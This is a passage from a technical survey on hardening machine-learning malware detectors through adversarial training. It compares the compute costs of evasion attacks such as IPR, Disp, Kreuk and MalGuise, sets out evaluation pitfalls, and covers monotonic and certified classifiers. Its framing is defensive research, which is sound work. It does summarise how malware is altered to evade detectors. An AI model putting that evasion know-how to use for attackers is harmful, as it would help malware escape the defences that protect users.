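Here $N$ is the number of adversarial samples, $s$ is the time to produce one, $W$ is the number of workers (processors or machines) producing them in parallel, and $T_{\text{train}}$ is the time ordinary training takes. If each sample takes 10 seconds, producing 100,000 takes 11.6 days with one worker and 5.6 hours with 50.

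The time per sample varies most. At the speeds Dyrmishi and colleagues measured, one worker would take about three minutes to produce 100,000 samples with PGD and 52 days with AIMED.

The time spent generating samples should include failed attempts. In *Phantomware*'s tests, the 11 generators each took between 7.5 and 153 minutes per malware family on average. Together they took about 655 minutes per family, or nearly 11 hours, although the paper reports about 7. If those averages hold for all 57 families, the 4,336 evasive samples took about 8.6 minutes each, not including the time to check that the altered programs still worked.

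Ordinary training can also be slow. *EMBER* (2018) reports that MalConv, which reads raw bytes, needed 25 hours per pass through the data, or more than ten days for ten passes. For a model that used prepared features, extracting them from the same files took 20 hours, and training took 3 hours on a 2015 laptop. That model ranked the files slightly better than MalConv did. Current hardware is faster, but reading raw bytes still makes both terms of the formula larger.

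### Thirty-one years for one pass

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, hardened MalConv against three attacks that edit Windows programs without changing what they do. IPR replaces or reorders instructions in place. Disp moves blocks of code elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that affect the classifier's score but not the program's behavior. Kreuk, named after its lead researcher, adds bytes to the end of the file.

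Each training batch contained four original programs and four adversarial ones, and one pass through the data took 55,000 batches. In earlier work, IPR had taken an average of 4,424 seconds per program. At that speed, generating the adversarial programs for one pass would take 4,424 × 4 × 55,000 seconds, or about 31 years.

The researchers split the work among more than 140 workers on thirteen servers, but each pass would still have taken about 80 days, so they also had to reduce the time per sample. The attack had run for days on some programs, and fixing the causes made IPR 16 times faster on the researchers' files, which were larger than those in the earlier work. They also limited how many times the attack could search through a program for useful changes. Earlier tests had allowed 200 of these iterations, but most successful Disp attacks needed only one.

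The table applies the formula to the 220,000 samples in one pass and leaves out ordinary training. The middle row uses a speed from *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, a 2024 follow-up by Lucas, Lin and colleagues. The three speeds come from different sets of files, so the comparison is approximate.

| IPR attack | Seconds per sample | One worker | 140 workers |
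|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, up to 200 iterations | 4,424 | 31 years | 80 days |
| Improved code, up to 200 iterations | 908 | 6.3 years | 17 days |
| Improved code, up to 5 iterations | 132 | 336 days | 2.4 days |

In practice, a pass took between one and ten days, depending on the attack and the iteration limit. The formula gives a minimum because it assumes that every worker is always busy.

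Parallel work also means that samples are slightly out of date. Each worker loads the latest classifier when it starts a program. By the time it finishes, the other workers have completed about 140 samples, enough for 35 updates. This probably matters little when each update is small, but adding workers makes the lag longer.

### What the cheaper samples gave up

Fewer iterations produce weaker samples. To measure the effect, Lucas and colleagues attacked each hardened classifier using 100 malicious programs that were not in its training data, and allowed these test attacks the full 200 iterations. The table shows the results for Disp, which had succeeded 90% of the time against the original classifier. The detection rate is for unaltered malware at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and was 96.1% before hardening. The last column gives the formula's minimum for one pass with 140 workers.

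| Iterations per training sample | Seconds per sample | Disp success rate | Detection rate | Hours per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 30% | 94.8% | 12 |
| 3 | 45 | 16% | 95.0% | 20 |
| 5 | 63 | 13% | 94.8% | 28 |
| 10 | 101 | 9% | 94.6% | 44 |

One iteration gave most of the protection in just over a quarter of the time that ten took. Going from one iteration to three was also worthwhile, since it took 60% more time and nearly halved the remaining success rate. The paper's best result for Disp is 5%, but this seems to apply only when the attack can increase the file size by at most 1%. The follow-up lists 5%, 8% and 11% for increases of up to 1%, 3% and 5%, while the original 90% is an average over all three limits.

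The iteration limit also limits how much the compute per attack can rise during training. Early in training, samples often evaded the classifier within a few iterations, but as the classifier became more robust, almost every attack ran to the limit.

Making the same kinds of changes at random, instead of choosing them with the gradient, saved little or no time and gave much less protection. Training on random Disp changes lowered the attack's success rate only from 90% to 78%, while training on guided ones lowered it to 13%. The guided samples took at most 20% longer to make. For IPR, random changes gave no protection and took 478 seconds per sample, compared with 132 for guided ones.

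Stopping early saved time but lowered detection of unaltered malware. After 10,000 batches, less than a fifth of the full pass, Disp training had already cut the attack's success rate to 21%, compared with 14% at the end. But the classifiers detected only 89.8% of unaltered malware at that point, and detection recovered to 94.8% by the end. The number of iterations barely affected detection, so a defender short of computing power should reduce iterations before batches. Finishing on clean data alone might also restore the detection rate, but it could undo some of the hardening.

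Larger changes in the training samples sometimes weakened the classifier. When the Kreuk attack could add up to 5% to a file's size, training on its samples cut the detection rate from 96% to 17%. Keeping false alarms at 0.1% then required such a strict threshold that attacks became easier. Training on samples with at most 1% added reduced the Kreuk attack's success rate from 84% to 30%, even though the test attacks could add up to 5%.

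### Protection against other attacks

If samples from a fast generator also protect against a slow one, the defender can avoid running the slow one. Training on samples from ten iterations of Disp cut the success rate of IPR from 26% to 13% and that of Kreuk from 84% to 55%. A single Disp iteration gave some protection against IPR but hardly any against Kreuk.

IPR samples took a lot of computing to generate, and training on them gave little protection against the other attacks. After a full pass of training on IPR samples, Disp still succeeded 81% of the time and Kreuk 83%. Kreuk samples took at most five seconds each to generate, and a full pass of training on them lowered IPR's success rate to 16%. Training on IPR samples for 10,000 batches lowered it to 15% but took roughly five times as much computing. However, Kreuk training reduced the detection rate to 90.1%, compared with 92.4% for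 the shorter IPR training.

Mixing all three attacks gave the broadest protection. After one pass, Disp succeeded 14% of the time, IPR 13% and Kreuk 21%. Each sample took an average of 66 seconds. When Lucas and colleagues altered programs with a different set of edits, such as renaming sections of the file, the classifier labelled 49% of them correctly, compared with 23% for the original classifier.

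After a full pass, the detection rate on unaltered malware at 0.1% false positives was 95.4% for IPR training, 94.8% for Disp, 91.2% for the mixture and 90.1% for Kreuk, compared with 96.1% for the original classifier. The mixture therefore missed 8.8% of this malware, more than double the original 3.9%, though the losses in detection look small next to the gains in robustness.

### Training on programs that do not run

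Most of the time per sample goes into keeping the program functional. Lucas and colleagues therefore also tried a generator called Greedy, which finds the bytes that most influence the classifier and replaces them whether or not the file still runs. With 1% of the bytes changed, training on these broken files lowered the success rates of Disp from 90% to 67%, IPR from 26% to 22% and Kreuk from 84% to 54%. It also lowered the detection rate to 86%, a larger drop than training on any of the three real attacks caused with the same 1% limit.

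The 2024 study's improved version of this method, GreedyBlock, changes bytes in one to five continuous blocks, as Disp and Kreuk do, instead of scattering them. Each batch includes one altered program instead of four, which reduces both the computation and the effect on ordinary detection. The researchers also added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it can't rely too much on a few bytes.

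The table compares the most robust classifier from each kind of training. Some of these classifiers appear to come from partway through the pass, so their detection rates can differ from the rates above. Success rates for Disp and Kreuk are averages over three file-size limits, and "strongest attack" is the highest success rate among the seven attack variants. A processor-day is one processor working for a day.

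| Trained on | IPR | Disp | Kreuk | Strongest attack | Detection rate | Processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial samples | 26 | 90 | 83 | 99 | 96 | – |
| IPR | 7 | 74 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 341 |
| Disp | 13 | 8 | 54 | 71 | 93 | 117 |
| Kreuk | 19 | 65 | 35 | 80 | 87 | 6 |
| All three | 13 | 14 | 21 | 33 | 91 | 173 |
| Greedy | 30 | 68 | 61 | 79 | 76 | 2 |
| GreedyBlock | 10 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 96 | 11 |

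GreedyBlock did better than the mixture of real attacks on every measure and used about 94% less compute. In the hardening study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, however, unrealistic samples gave no protection against real malware. GreedyBlock changes the same kind of input as the real attacks, in a similar pattern, which supports the view that resembling the attack matters more than being realisable.

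The comparison is somewhat biased towards GreedyBlock. The researchers trained 375 classifiers with different settings and picked the most robust by testing them on the same 100 programs and attacks that produced the published results. The older methods had far fewer attempts. The study also changed the samples, the dropout and the length of training together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the samples.

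The saving is in computation and doesn't necessarily reduce elapsed time. GreedyBlock ran as a single process, so the best classifier took nearly 11 days to train. According to the formula, 140 workers would need at least 30 hours to produce the mixture's samples.

Testing then takes the most computing. Lucas and colleagues estimate that attacking one of the 2023 classifiers with the full test suite took an average of 1.5 million processor-seconds, or about 17 days, which is longer than GreedyBlock's training. Attacking all 375 classifiers took several months. They therefore looked for faster measurements that could predict robustness, such as how smoothly the classifier's score responds to changes in the bytes, and how often the fast Kreuk attack succeeds. Predictions from these measurements correlated with the full test results at 0.90 or higher. By running the full tests only on the most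 promising classifiers, a defender could find the most robust one with 50% to 80% less computing. Stopping unpromising training runs early also sped up training by as much as 40%.

### Editing reports instead of running programs

AutoRobust avoids most of its sample cost by editing behaviour reports instead of running the altered programs, which would take 150 seconds each. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues worked out how many hours training would take if every change required a new run:

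$$T = m \times i \times \frac{150}{3600}$$

Here $m$ is the number of changes per round (50,000 to 200,000) and $i$ is the number of rounds (15). The total is 31,250 to 125,000 hours, from which they derived an average of about seven years. This average is about 1,360 times the 45 hours they needed to edit the reports.

The seven-year figure assumes that one program runs at a time. A hundred sandboxes in parallel would reduce it to about 26 days. Each sandbox would have to work on a different program, because the agent needs the result of one change before choosing the next. Even then, editing reports would be far faster and need much less equipment.

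Attackers can't take this shortcut, because they need a working program, not just a plausible report. They have to build the changes into the program, run it to see what report it produces, and start again if the classifier still detects it. They also have to make many changes at once, without learning how each one affected the score.

REPLICANT uses the same shortcut for Android apps. McFadden and colleagues calculated in advance how each gadget changes the features, so the policy can try a gadget during training without building an app. For one of their feature sets, this means 3,143 calculations, one per gadget. Each trial then only has to set the affected features to 1.

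The shortcut requires an intermediate description that a defender can edit reliably. MalConv reads the file itself, so there is no simpler description to edit, and its defenders had to choose between slow edits that keep the program working and fast ones that break it.

### When a trained generator pays for itself

A trained generator has a high initial cost and then produces samples almost for free. It uses less computing than a search once the number of samples exceeds

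$$N^{*} = \frac{G}{s_{\text{search}} - s_{\text{gen}}}$$

Here $G$ is the time to train the generator, $s_{\text{search}}$ is the time per sample for the search, and $s_{\text{gen}}$ is the time per sample for the trained generator.

Suppose the generator takes 20 hours (72,000 seconds) to train and then produces samples in negligible time, while the search takes 66 seconds per sample, the average for the mixture of attacks on MalConv. The break-even point is 72,000 / 66, or about 1,100 samples. If the search took one second per sample, the break-even point would be 72,000 samples.

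This calculation counts total computation. If the defender cares more about how soon the samples are ready, the number of workers matters, because a search is easy to split across machines, while training a generator often isn't. With 140 workers, the search in this example produces a sample about every half second. If the generator trains on one machine, the break-even point rises to about 153,000 samples.

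The defender also has to train another generator whenever the updated classifier needs one, as happened in every round of AutoRobust and REPLICANT. Fifteen rounds at 20 hours each would take 300 hours. Doubling the policy training every five rounds, as REPLICANT does, would raise the total to 700 hours.

The table combines these illustrative costs with the numbers of distinct samples that REPLICANT actually found under its doubling schedule.

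| Round | Generator training, hours (illustrative) | Samples needed to break even | Distinct samples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,091 | 16,209 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,091 | 1,717 |
| 6 | 40 | 2,182 | 1,998 |
| 10 | 40 | 2,182 | 541 |
| 11 | 80 | 4,364 | 3,444 |
| 15 | 80 | 4,364 | 221 |

On these numbers, the trained generator takes much less time than a search in the first round and is still worthwhile in the fifth, but a search would take less time in all the later rounds shown. The real crossover could be later, because a search also slows down and repeats itself as the classifier hardens. A defender can estimate the crossover by dividing the time each generator took in the last round by the number of new samples it found.

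A generator that needs less computing may still be the wrong choice if the classifier trained on its samples is easy to evade. REPLICANT's samples gave much better protection than those from the greedy attack APG.

### Shortcuts that use gradients

If the classifier's inputs are continuous, generating adversarial samples takes little computation beyond the gradients. An ordinary training step runs the network forwards to compute its output and backwards to compute the gradient for its parameters. PGD with $K$ steps adds $K$ more forward and backward passes, so training takes up to $K + 1$ times as long, or up to six times with five steps.

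One backward pass can provide gradients for both the parameters and the input, but standard adversarial training uses only one of them at a time. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi et al., 2019) uses both. Its method repeats each batch several times, updating the network and the adversarial images together each time. It makes proportionally fewer passes through the dataset, so it needs about as much computation as ordinary training.

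In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter returned to a single gradient step but started it from a random point near the image. This worked nearly as well as PGD in their tests, but such training can fail suddenly. The network still resists single-step attacks but loses its resistance to stronger ones, so the defender needs to run a multi-step attack regularly to notice the failure.

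Lucas and colleagues rule out both methods for detectors that read raw bytes, because a small step along the gradient does not produce another valid program. For the same reason, the methods suit tabular data better when the features are continuous and few rules connect them.

Text can't change smoothly either, but a language classifier first converts each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and these can. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2017), added a small change to the embeddings in the direction that increases the loss fastest:

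$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the change. If $g$ is (3, 4) and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the change is (0.3, 0.4). This method adds one forward and backward pass per batch and doesn't need to search for synonyms. The meaning can't flip because the words stay the same.

Miyato and colleagues presented adversarial training on word embeddings as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not as a defence, because attackers can only submit real words. FreeLB, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes several steps and combines the parameter gradients from all of them into one update, so every backward pass helps train the model. It was also mainly meant to improve performance on ordinary text. A defender can try either method with little compute, but should test the result with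 attacks that change actual words.

*Phantomware* also works on embeddings, but without a gradient search. It spends most of its time choosing the benign programs it starts from, so its running time depends mainly on the size of the benign collection, which was about 45,000 programs in the tests. Generating more samples adds little time.

### Hardening late and attacking less of the data

Adversarial fine-tuning saves time by hardening the classifier only at the end of training. If only the last of ten training passes includes adversarial samples, the loop needs a tenth as many. Lucas and colleagues hardened a fully trained MalConv for one pass. At 66 seconds per sample, that pass took about 170 processor-days, and ten passes would have taken about 1,700. AutoRobust also started from a trained network. Neither study compared this with hardening from the beginning, so the loss in robustness,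 if any, is unknown.

Recent figures show that attacking only part of the data can save even more. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, hardened a Windows malware detector that its operators update monthly. Each update uses a fixed set of older programs and 500 newly labelled ones. The detector converts each file into an image, so PGD can change its input directly. To make realisable samples, they used the MalGuise attack, which edits the program and checks the detector's score after each change.

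The table shows the time for one monthly update on a single graphics card, with 30 parallel workers running MalGuise. The detection rate is for unaltered malware. The detection and attack success rates are both averages over false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

| Adversarial samples | Hours per update | PGD success rate | MalGuise success rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
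| PGD, new programs | 0.71 | 28.6 | 15.0 | 68.4 |
| PGD, old and new programs | 0.90 | 3.2 | 13.8 | 66.6 |
| MalGuise, new programs | 0.76 | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| MalGuise, old and new programs | 18.40 | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

Running MalGuise on the older programs as well took 18.4 hours, 24 times as long as running it without them. Altering the older programs took 17.7 of those hours, and training took 0.2. Including them lowered the attack's success rate by only two percentage points and cut the detection rate by more than half.

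Li and colleagues blame the lower detection rate on using the samples to replace the original malware's features instead of adding to them. Morris and colleagues lost accuracy on clean text after a similar replacement. Mixing in the original programs might avoid much of the loss, but it would not reduce the 17.7 hours.

Including the older programs was clearly worthwhile against PGD, since it cut the success rate from 28.6% to 3.2% with 11 more minutes of computing. But the PGD samples gave no protection against MalGuise, which edits programs. Altering only the new programs with MalGuise took about as long and cut that attack's success rate by more than half.

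## Testing whether the classifier has become harder to evade

When the attack success rate falls during training, either the classifier has improved or the generator has stopped finding its weaknesses. A separate test has to distinguish the two. Its steps, in order, are:

1. Choose a false-positive rate and reset every model's threshold to meet it.
2. Train on older data and test on newer data.
3. Keep all versions of a source object on the same side of the split.
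4. Retrain the training generator from scratch against the hardened classifier.
5. Attack with at least one different generator.
6. Raise the attacker's budget until the attack succeeds.
7. Report clean performance beside every robustness figure.

### Preparing a fair comparison

Hardening often raises the scores of benign files as well as those of malware altered to evade detection. Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of benign files and catches 40% of altered malware, and after hardening it flags 2% and catches 90% at the same threshold. If the original classifier would have caught 75% with its threshold lowered to flag 2% of benign files, then lowering the threshold would have produced 35 of the 50 percentage points gained. When this effect is mistaken for added robustness, the results show false alarms rising together with detection of both unaltered and altered malware.

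The defender should set each threshold on a large set of benign files kept out of training. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, 1,000 benign files produce about one false alarm, too few to set a threshold reliably. Accuracy is a poor substitute for the false-positive rate. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues counted a report as evasive when its score fell to 0.5 or below, and gave the hardened malware detector's clean accuracy as 99.1%. A third of their programs were harmless, so if the test set had the same mix, the false-positive rate could have been from 0 to 2.7%.

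A random split of the data lets the classifier train on programs from the same period as those in the test, which real defenders can't do. A sign of this mistake is that robustness drops when the same attack runs on newer malware. McFadden and colleagues' black-box attack on unhardened detectors succeeded against 70.0% of malware from the detectors' training year, 78.7% from the following year and 95.4% from three years later. The choice of features should also use only the older data, because choosing them with data from the test period gives the classifier information about the future.

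An adversarial sample shares most of its features with the program it came from. If altered versions of one program are in both the training and test sets, the classifier may simply recognise the program. To check for this, the defender can run the same attack on programs from the training set and on new ones. A much lower success rate on the training programs suggests memorisation. To keep versions of one program out of both sets, the defender should split the source programs before generating samples. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* separates whole malware families, training on 120 and testing on 550 others. For text, all paraphrases of one message belong in the same set.

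### Attacking the hardened classifier

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues measured robustness in two ways during AutoRobust's 15 rounds. The retrained network's accuracy on samples from the latest agent stayed near 100% throughout, while the success rate of new agents was still falling. A defender who relied on the accuracy measure would have stopped too early, because its test samples came from the same policy as the training samples and had the same patterns. AutoRobust's final test avoided this problem by using a new agent, trained for longer than the earlier ones. For an attack that uses a search with no training, the equivalent is to rerun the search on the hardened classifier instead of reusing stored samples.

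A low attack success rate on stored samples is weak evidence that a classifier will resist an attacker who adapts to it. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) used eight attacks to alter records of hostile network traffic so that they fooled a neural network. Training a group of decision trees on such records cut the average attack success rate from 41% to 3%. But the same eight attacks supplied both the training and test samples, and all of them targeted the neural network, so no attacker searched for weaknesses in the hardened trees. The test also split the data at random instead of by date and did not check whether real traffic could produce the altered records. Alatawi limits the claim to samples transferred from another model.

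The second generator should search differently or use different edits, ideally both. If the apparent robustness disappears, as it did when REPLICANT attacked detectors hardened on a greedy attack's samples, the classifier had learned patterns specific to the first generator. Soltani and colleagues applied the same idea to network traffic by training on one generator's samples and testing on another's.

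Some attacks fail because the classifier gives them no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues, who broke several image defences of this kind, listed the signs:

- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- A single-step attack does better than a many-step one.
- Random changes find adversarial samples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

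A defender who sees any of these should replace the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation, or switch to a search that needs only scores or labels.

An attack is limited by the number of changes allowed and the effort available for finding them. The test should raise both limits and plot the success rate against each. If the curve levels off well below 100%, the attack may be faulty, or the permitted changes may be insufficient. Running the same attack on an unhardened classifier helps to show which explanation is right. AutoRobust's test ended at 2,000 changes, when only 1.6% of malicious reports escaped detection, so the number of changes at which the defence fails is unknown. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* gave each attack 60 seconds per program, and more time might have allowed some of the programs that were still detected to evade the classifier.

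A classifier can also look robust because it detects almost nothing in the first place, which leaves attackers few samples to disguise. Suppose model A detects 95% of malware and 20% of that escapes after an attack, while model B detects 60% and 5% of that escapes. B has the lower attack success rate, but A still detects 76% of the attacked malware and B only 57%.

Combining the measures into one score can hide this kind of difference. Alatawi's Robustness Index adds balanced accuracy and F1 score, subtracts the attack success rate, then adds 1 and divides by 3. A model with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, in that order, gets the same index, 0.83, as one with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. Alatawi also reports the separate measures, which a defender needs to choose between such models.

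### Five pitfalls in tests of adversarial training

Bostani and colleagues identified five common mistakes while testing their Android detectors. The first is to credit training with protection that comes from the limit on the attacker. With no limit, their two realistic attacks fooled the unhardened models that used sparse features on at least 99.3% of apps. With a tight limit, the attacks failed more often against the same models. Bostani and colleagues correct for this with the formula

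$$R_{AT} = R_h - (R_{v1} - R_{v2})$$

Here $R_h$ is the hardened model's robust accuracy under a limited attack, $R_{v1}$ is the original model's under the same attack, and $R_{v2}$ is the original model's under an unlimited attack. If these are 70%, 30% and 10%, the formula gives 50% as the contribution of training. That figure still includes the 10% accuracy that the original model had under the unlimited attack. Subtracting the original model's full 30% gives a gain of 40 points, which is a better measure of what training added.

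The second pitfall is testing against attackers with only one level of knowledge. Even a white-box attack may not be the worst case. On the dense features, the unhardened neural network correctly labelled 8.3% of apps altered by the white-box PK-Greedy, but only 0.6% of those altered by the black-box EvadeDroid. Adversarial training doesn't remove the problem. The sparse-feature network hardened on PK-Greedy's samples failed against EvadeDroid.

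Third, randomness in training can affect the results. Bostani and colleagues trained the same model twice with the same settings and got different F1 scores, so a small difference between two models may be due to chance. They recommend fixing the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. This makes a run repeatable but does not show how much the result depends on the seed, so a defender should also repeat the test with several seeds. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports one case in which an attack's success rate averaged 76.2% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 18 points.

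The fourth pitfall is drawing conclusions from a single set of features. The same training can work on dense features and fail on sparse ones, so Bostani and colleagues suggest trying several sets before choosing one.

The fifth problem is testing with attacks that could not produce working malware. They note that some earlier studies added bytes to unused parts of Windows files, and that cleaning the files before classification might remove those bytes. Such a test can make a classifier look weaker than it is by counting evasions that no attacker could carry out. It can also make a hardened classifier look stronger than it is, if training covered the impossible changes but not the realistic ones.

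### AutoRobust's theorem

Even a careful test can only show that particular attackers failed. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove a theorem about the best possible one. Suppose an attacker receives a reward of 1 for evading the classifier within a set number of steps and 0 otherwise. The classifier resists the listed changes with probability $p$ exactly when the best attacker's expected reward is $1-p$:

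$$p = 1 - \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R], \qquad R \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $\pi$ is the attacker's policy and $R$ is its reward. Because the reward is always 0 or 1, its average equals the share of attempts that earn 1, which is the attack success rate. The best policy has the highest such rate by definition, so no attacker limited to the same changes and steps can do better. This argument holds for any classifier and any list of changes that keep the program working.

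The theorem nearly restates the definition of robustness, but it is useful because it turns robustness into a quantity that reinforcement learning can estimate. However, researchers can measure only the agent they trained. If that agent succeeds at a rate of $q$, the best attacker succeeds at least as often, so $p$ is at most $1-q$. AutoRobust's 1.6% success rate therefore suggests that $p$ is at most 98.4%, and it could be much lower.

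The paper relies on the policy gradient theorem to find the optimal policy, but the theorem only gives a direction in which to improve a policy and does not ensure that training reaches the best one. Measuring $p$ with a suboptimal policy can greatly overstate it. Against a random forest hardened on greedy samples, the greedy attack succeeded 7.8% of the time, which would suggest a $p$ of about 92%. REPLICANT used the same gadgets and succeeded 77.4% of the time, so the true value was at most about 23%.

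Even if an attack fails on all of $n$ randomly chosen programs, its true success rate could be as high as about $3/n$ at the 95% confidence level, or 1% for 300 programs. The probability $p$ is also an average over programs, so a value of 98% may mean that 2% of programs always escape detection. An attacker who finds out which ones can keep using them.

### Monotonic classifiers

For some kinds of change, a defender can get a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. A *monotonic* classifier never lowers an input's score when a feature increases:

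$$x' \ge x \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') \ge f(x)$$

If adding features never lowers a classifier's score, attackers who can only add features cannot disguise a malicious program that the classifier detects. The simplest example is a linear classifier with no negative weights. Adding the "good words" that defeated early spam filters would not lower its score.

The drawback of a monotonic classifier is that benign features cannot lower a program's maliciousness score. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one and a few more, the classifier must rate it at least as malicious. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of the malware in their data when the classifier used the 10,000 most useful features, and 3% when it used all of them.

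The MalSets detector reads every feature of an Android app. A text encoder, which converts any string into a list of numbers, lets it process features that did not exist when it was trained. A neural network then turns each feature into 200 values, and MalSets keeps the largest value in each position across all features. The last layer adds up these 200 maximums using weights that cannot be negative.

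Suppose there are only two positions, with weights of 2 and 0.5, and the malware's largest values are 0.9 and 0.2. The score is 1.9. If an attacker adds a harmless feature with values of 0.1 and 0.6, the largest values become 0.9 and 0.6, and the score rises to 2.1. In an ordinary network, which sums the values and allows negative ones, the added feature could have lowered the score.

Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating each detector every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The table compares ordinary models with their monotonic versions. The attacker uses APG, has full knowledge of the model, and can add up to 100 gadgets.

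| Model | Ordinary: F1 | Ordinary: attack success | Monotonic: F1 | Monotonic: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 100 | 23.6 | 0 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 100 | 23.9 | 0 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 100 | 13.1 | 0 |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 96.5 | 38.4 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the mathematics, so they mainly confirm that the software works. The F1 scores are more informative. Monotonicity lowered the F1 scores of the older designs by 23% to 65%, and that of MalSets by about 20%. MalSets scored slightly higher than the ordinary DeepDrebin network, but lower than the best ordinary detectors. Most of its lead over older monotonic models came from its design, since a version restricted to the same 10,000 features still scored 35.0. All these results come from one collection of apps from one store.

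The whole calculation must be monotonic. When Herzog and colleagues removed negative weights only from DeepDrebin's last layer, APG still succeeded every time, because added features could lower the values that reached that layer.

The guarantee covers only additions. An attacker can still lower the score by removing or rewriting malicious code, and the guarantee does not prevent poisoning. An attack on the feature extractor, like the one Tong and colleagues built, could also hide features that are still in the file.

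Monotonic classifiers work best when attackers mostly add content and can add it without limit. They can also supplement a hardened classifier. If the system flags whatever either classifier flags, adding content cannot hide malware that the monotonic one detects. The combined false-positive rate can be as high as the sum of the two separate rates, so both thresholds may need to be stricter. If attackers can replace or remove content, adversarial training on those changes is the better main defence.

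### Detectors that are robust by design

A monotonic classifier gives no protection if attackers can lower its inputs. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that a detector is robust when its classifier is monotonic and the attacker's changes can never decrease a feature. However, attackers can decrease many common features. For example, if a suspicious byte makes up 10% of a file, doubling the file's size with other bytes reduces that share to 5%.

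The study compares EMBER's several thousand standard features for Windows programs with 40 hand-picked features whose values are hard to reduce without the source code. It ran eight black-box attacks on 200 detected malicious programs for each model. The table shows each model's area under the curve (AUC) on clean files and the percentage of programs that none of the attacks could disguise.

| Features | Model | AUC | Programs still detected |
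|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hand-picked | Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2 | 100 |
| 40 hand-picked | Random forest | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| EMBER | Monotonic boosted trees | 92.7 | 73.5 |
| EMBER | Random forest | 96.2 | 81.0 |
| EMBER, without features the attacks lowered | Monotonic boosted trees | 86.7 | 100 |
| EMBER, without features the attacks lowered | Random forest | 95.2 | 100 |
| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0 | 96.0 |

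On EMBER's features, the monotonic trees were easier to evade than the ordinary forest. Removing the features whose values had fallen in sample attacks made both models resist every attack in the test. The forest lost only one point of AUC, but it has no guarantee of robustness. Even with no evasions among 200 programs, the true evasion rate could be up to 1.5%.

The study's own system, ERDALT, learns from examples of attacks how to combine fragile features into more robust ones. For example, if an attacker replaces one system function with an equivalent, the count of the first falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, but their sum stays the same, so a monotonic classifier can use the sum safely. ERDALT's guarantee holds only if the defender knows every effect the attacker's changes can have on the features, and if these effects are the same for every program. In the test, 4%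 of programs still evaded detection.

Adversarial training on the same attacks gave about the same robustness as ERDALT without lowering AUC, so ERDALT is not clearly the better choice. Combining the two stopped every attack but reduced the AUC to 85.5. For most defenders, it is more useful to find and remove fragile features before hardening the classifier.

The study also proves that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier applied to suitably processed features. The proof doesn't help to find the right processing, because the processed feature can simply be the robust detector's own output.

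### Guarantees against a narrower set of changes

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that full monotonicity lowered an earlier malware classifier's detection rate on newer files by 13%. It proposes weaker guarantees based on a PDF's tree of components. For example, an attacker cannot make a malicious file look benign by inserting content if one of the main branches is left untouched. Such a guarantee restricts the classifier less than full monotonicity, but it does not cover an attacker who can edit every branch.

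*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) bases its guarantees on what each change costs the attacker. One guarantee limits how far an attacker can lower the classifier's score by changing cheap features. If the limit is 3 and the classifier blocks messages that score above 0, changing only these features can't unblock a message that scores 5, but it may unblock one that scores 2. This suits spam and fake-account detection, where some features cost money to change and others are free.

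### Randomised smoothing for program files

*Randomised smoothing* guarantees robustness to a small number of changes of any kind. The classifier labels many randomly altered copies of an input, and the most common label becomes the final one. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to raw program files by deleting bytes at random from each copy, and trained the underlying classifier on files with deleted bytes so that it could handle the missing data.

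Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ bytes. If each byte disappears with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, all the replaced bytes disappear from a share $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ of the copies, and the attack cannot affect those votes. The prediction is therefore safe against up to

$$r^{*} = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1 + \nu - \mu)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $\mu$ is the winning label's share of the votes and $\nu$ is the share it needs, normally 0.5. The brackets mean rounding down. The same formula covers any mixture of replaced, inserted and deleted bytes. With a deletion probability of 99.5% and 99% of the votes, $r^{*}$ is 134 bytes. In this example, the classifier sees only about one byte in 200 of each copy.

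Applied to MalConv, the method correctly labelled 91% of files with a guarantee covering at least 128 changed bytes. It needed about 1,000 classifications per file. The guarantee is statistical because it rests on a sample of the possible copies. The classifier declines to answer when the vote is too close. The defender can adjust the thresholds to give malicious files more protection and benign files less.

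Huang and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minor, while *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* calls it significant. Part of the disagreement may be about how much loss is acceptable, and the loss also depends on how many bytes the method deletes. A clearer limitation is that the guarantee covers only 128 bytes, while an attack that adds 1% to a one-megabyte program inserts about 10,000.

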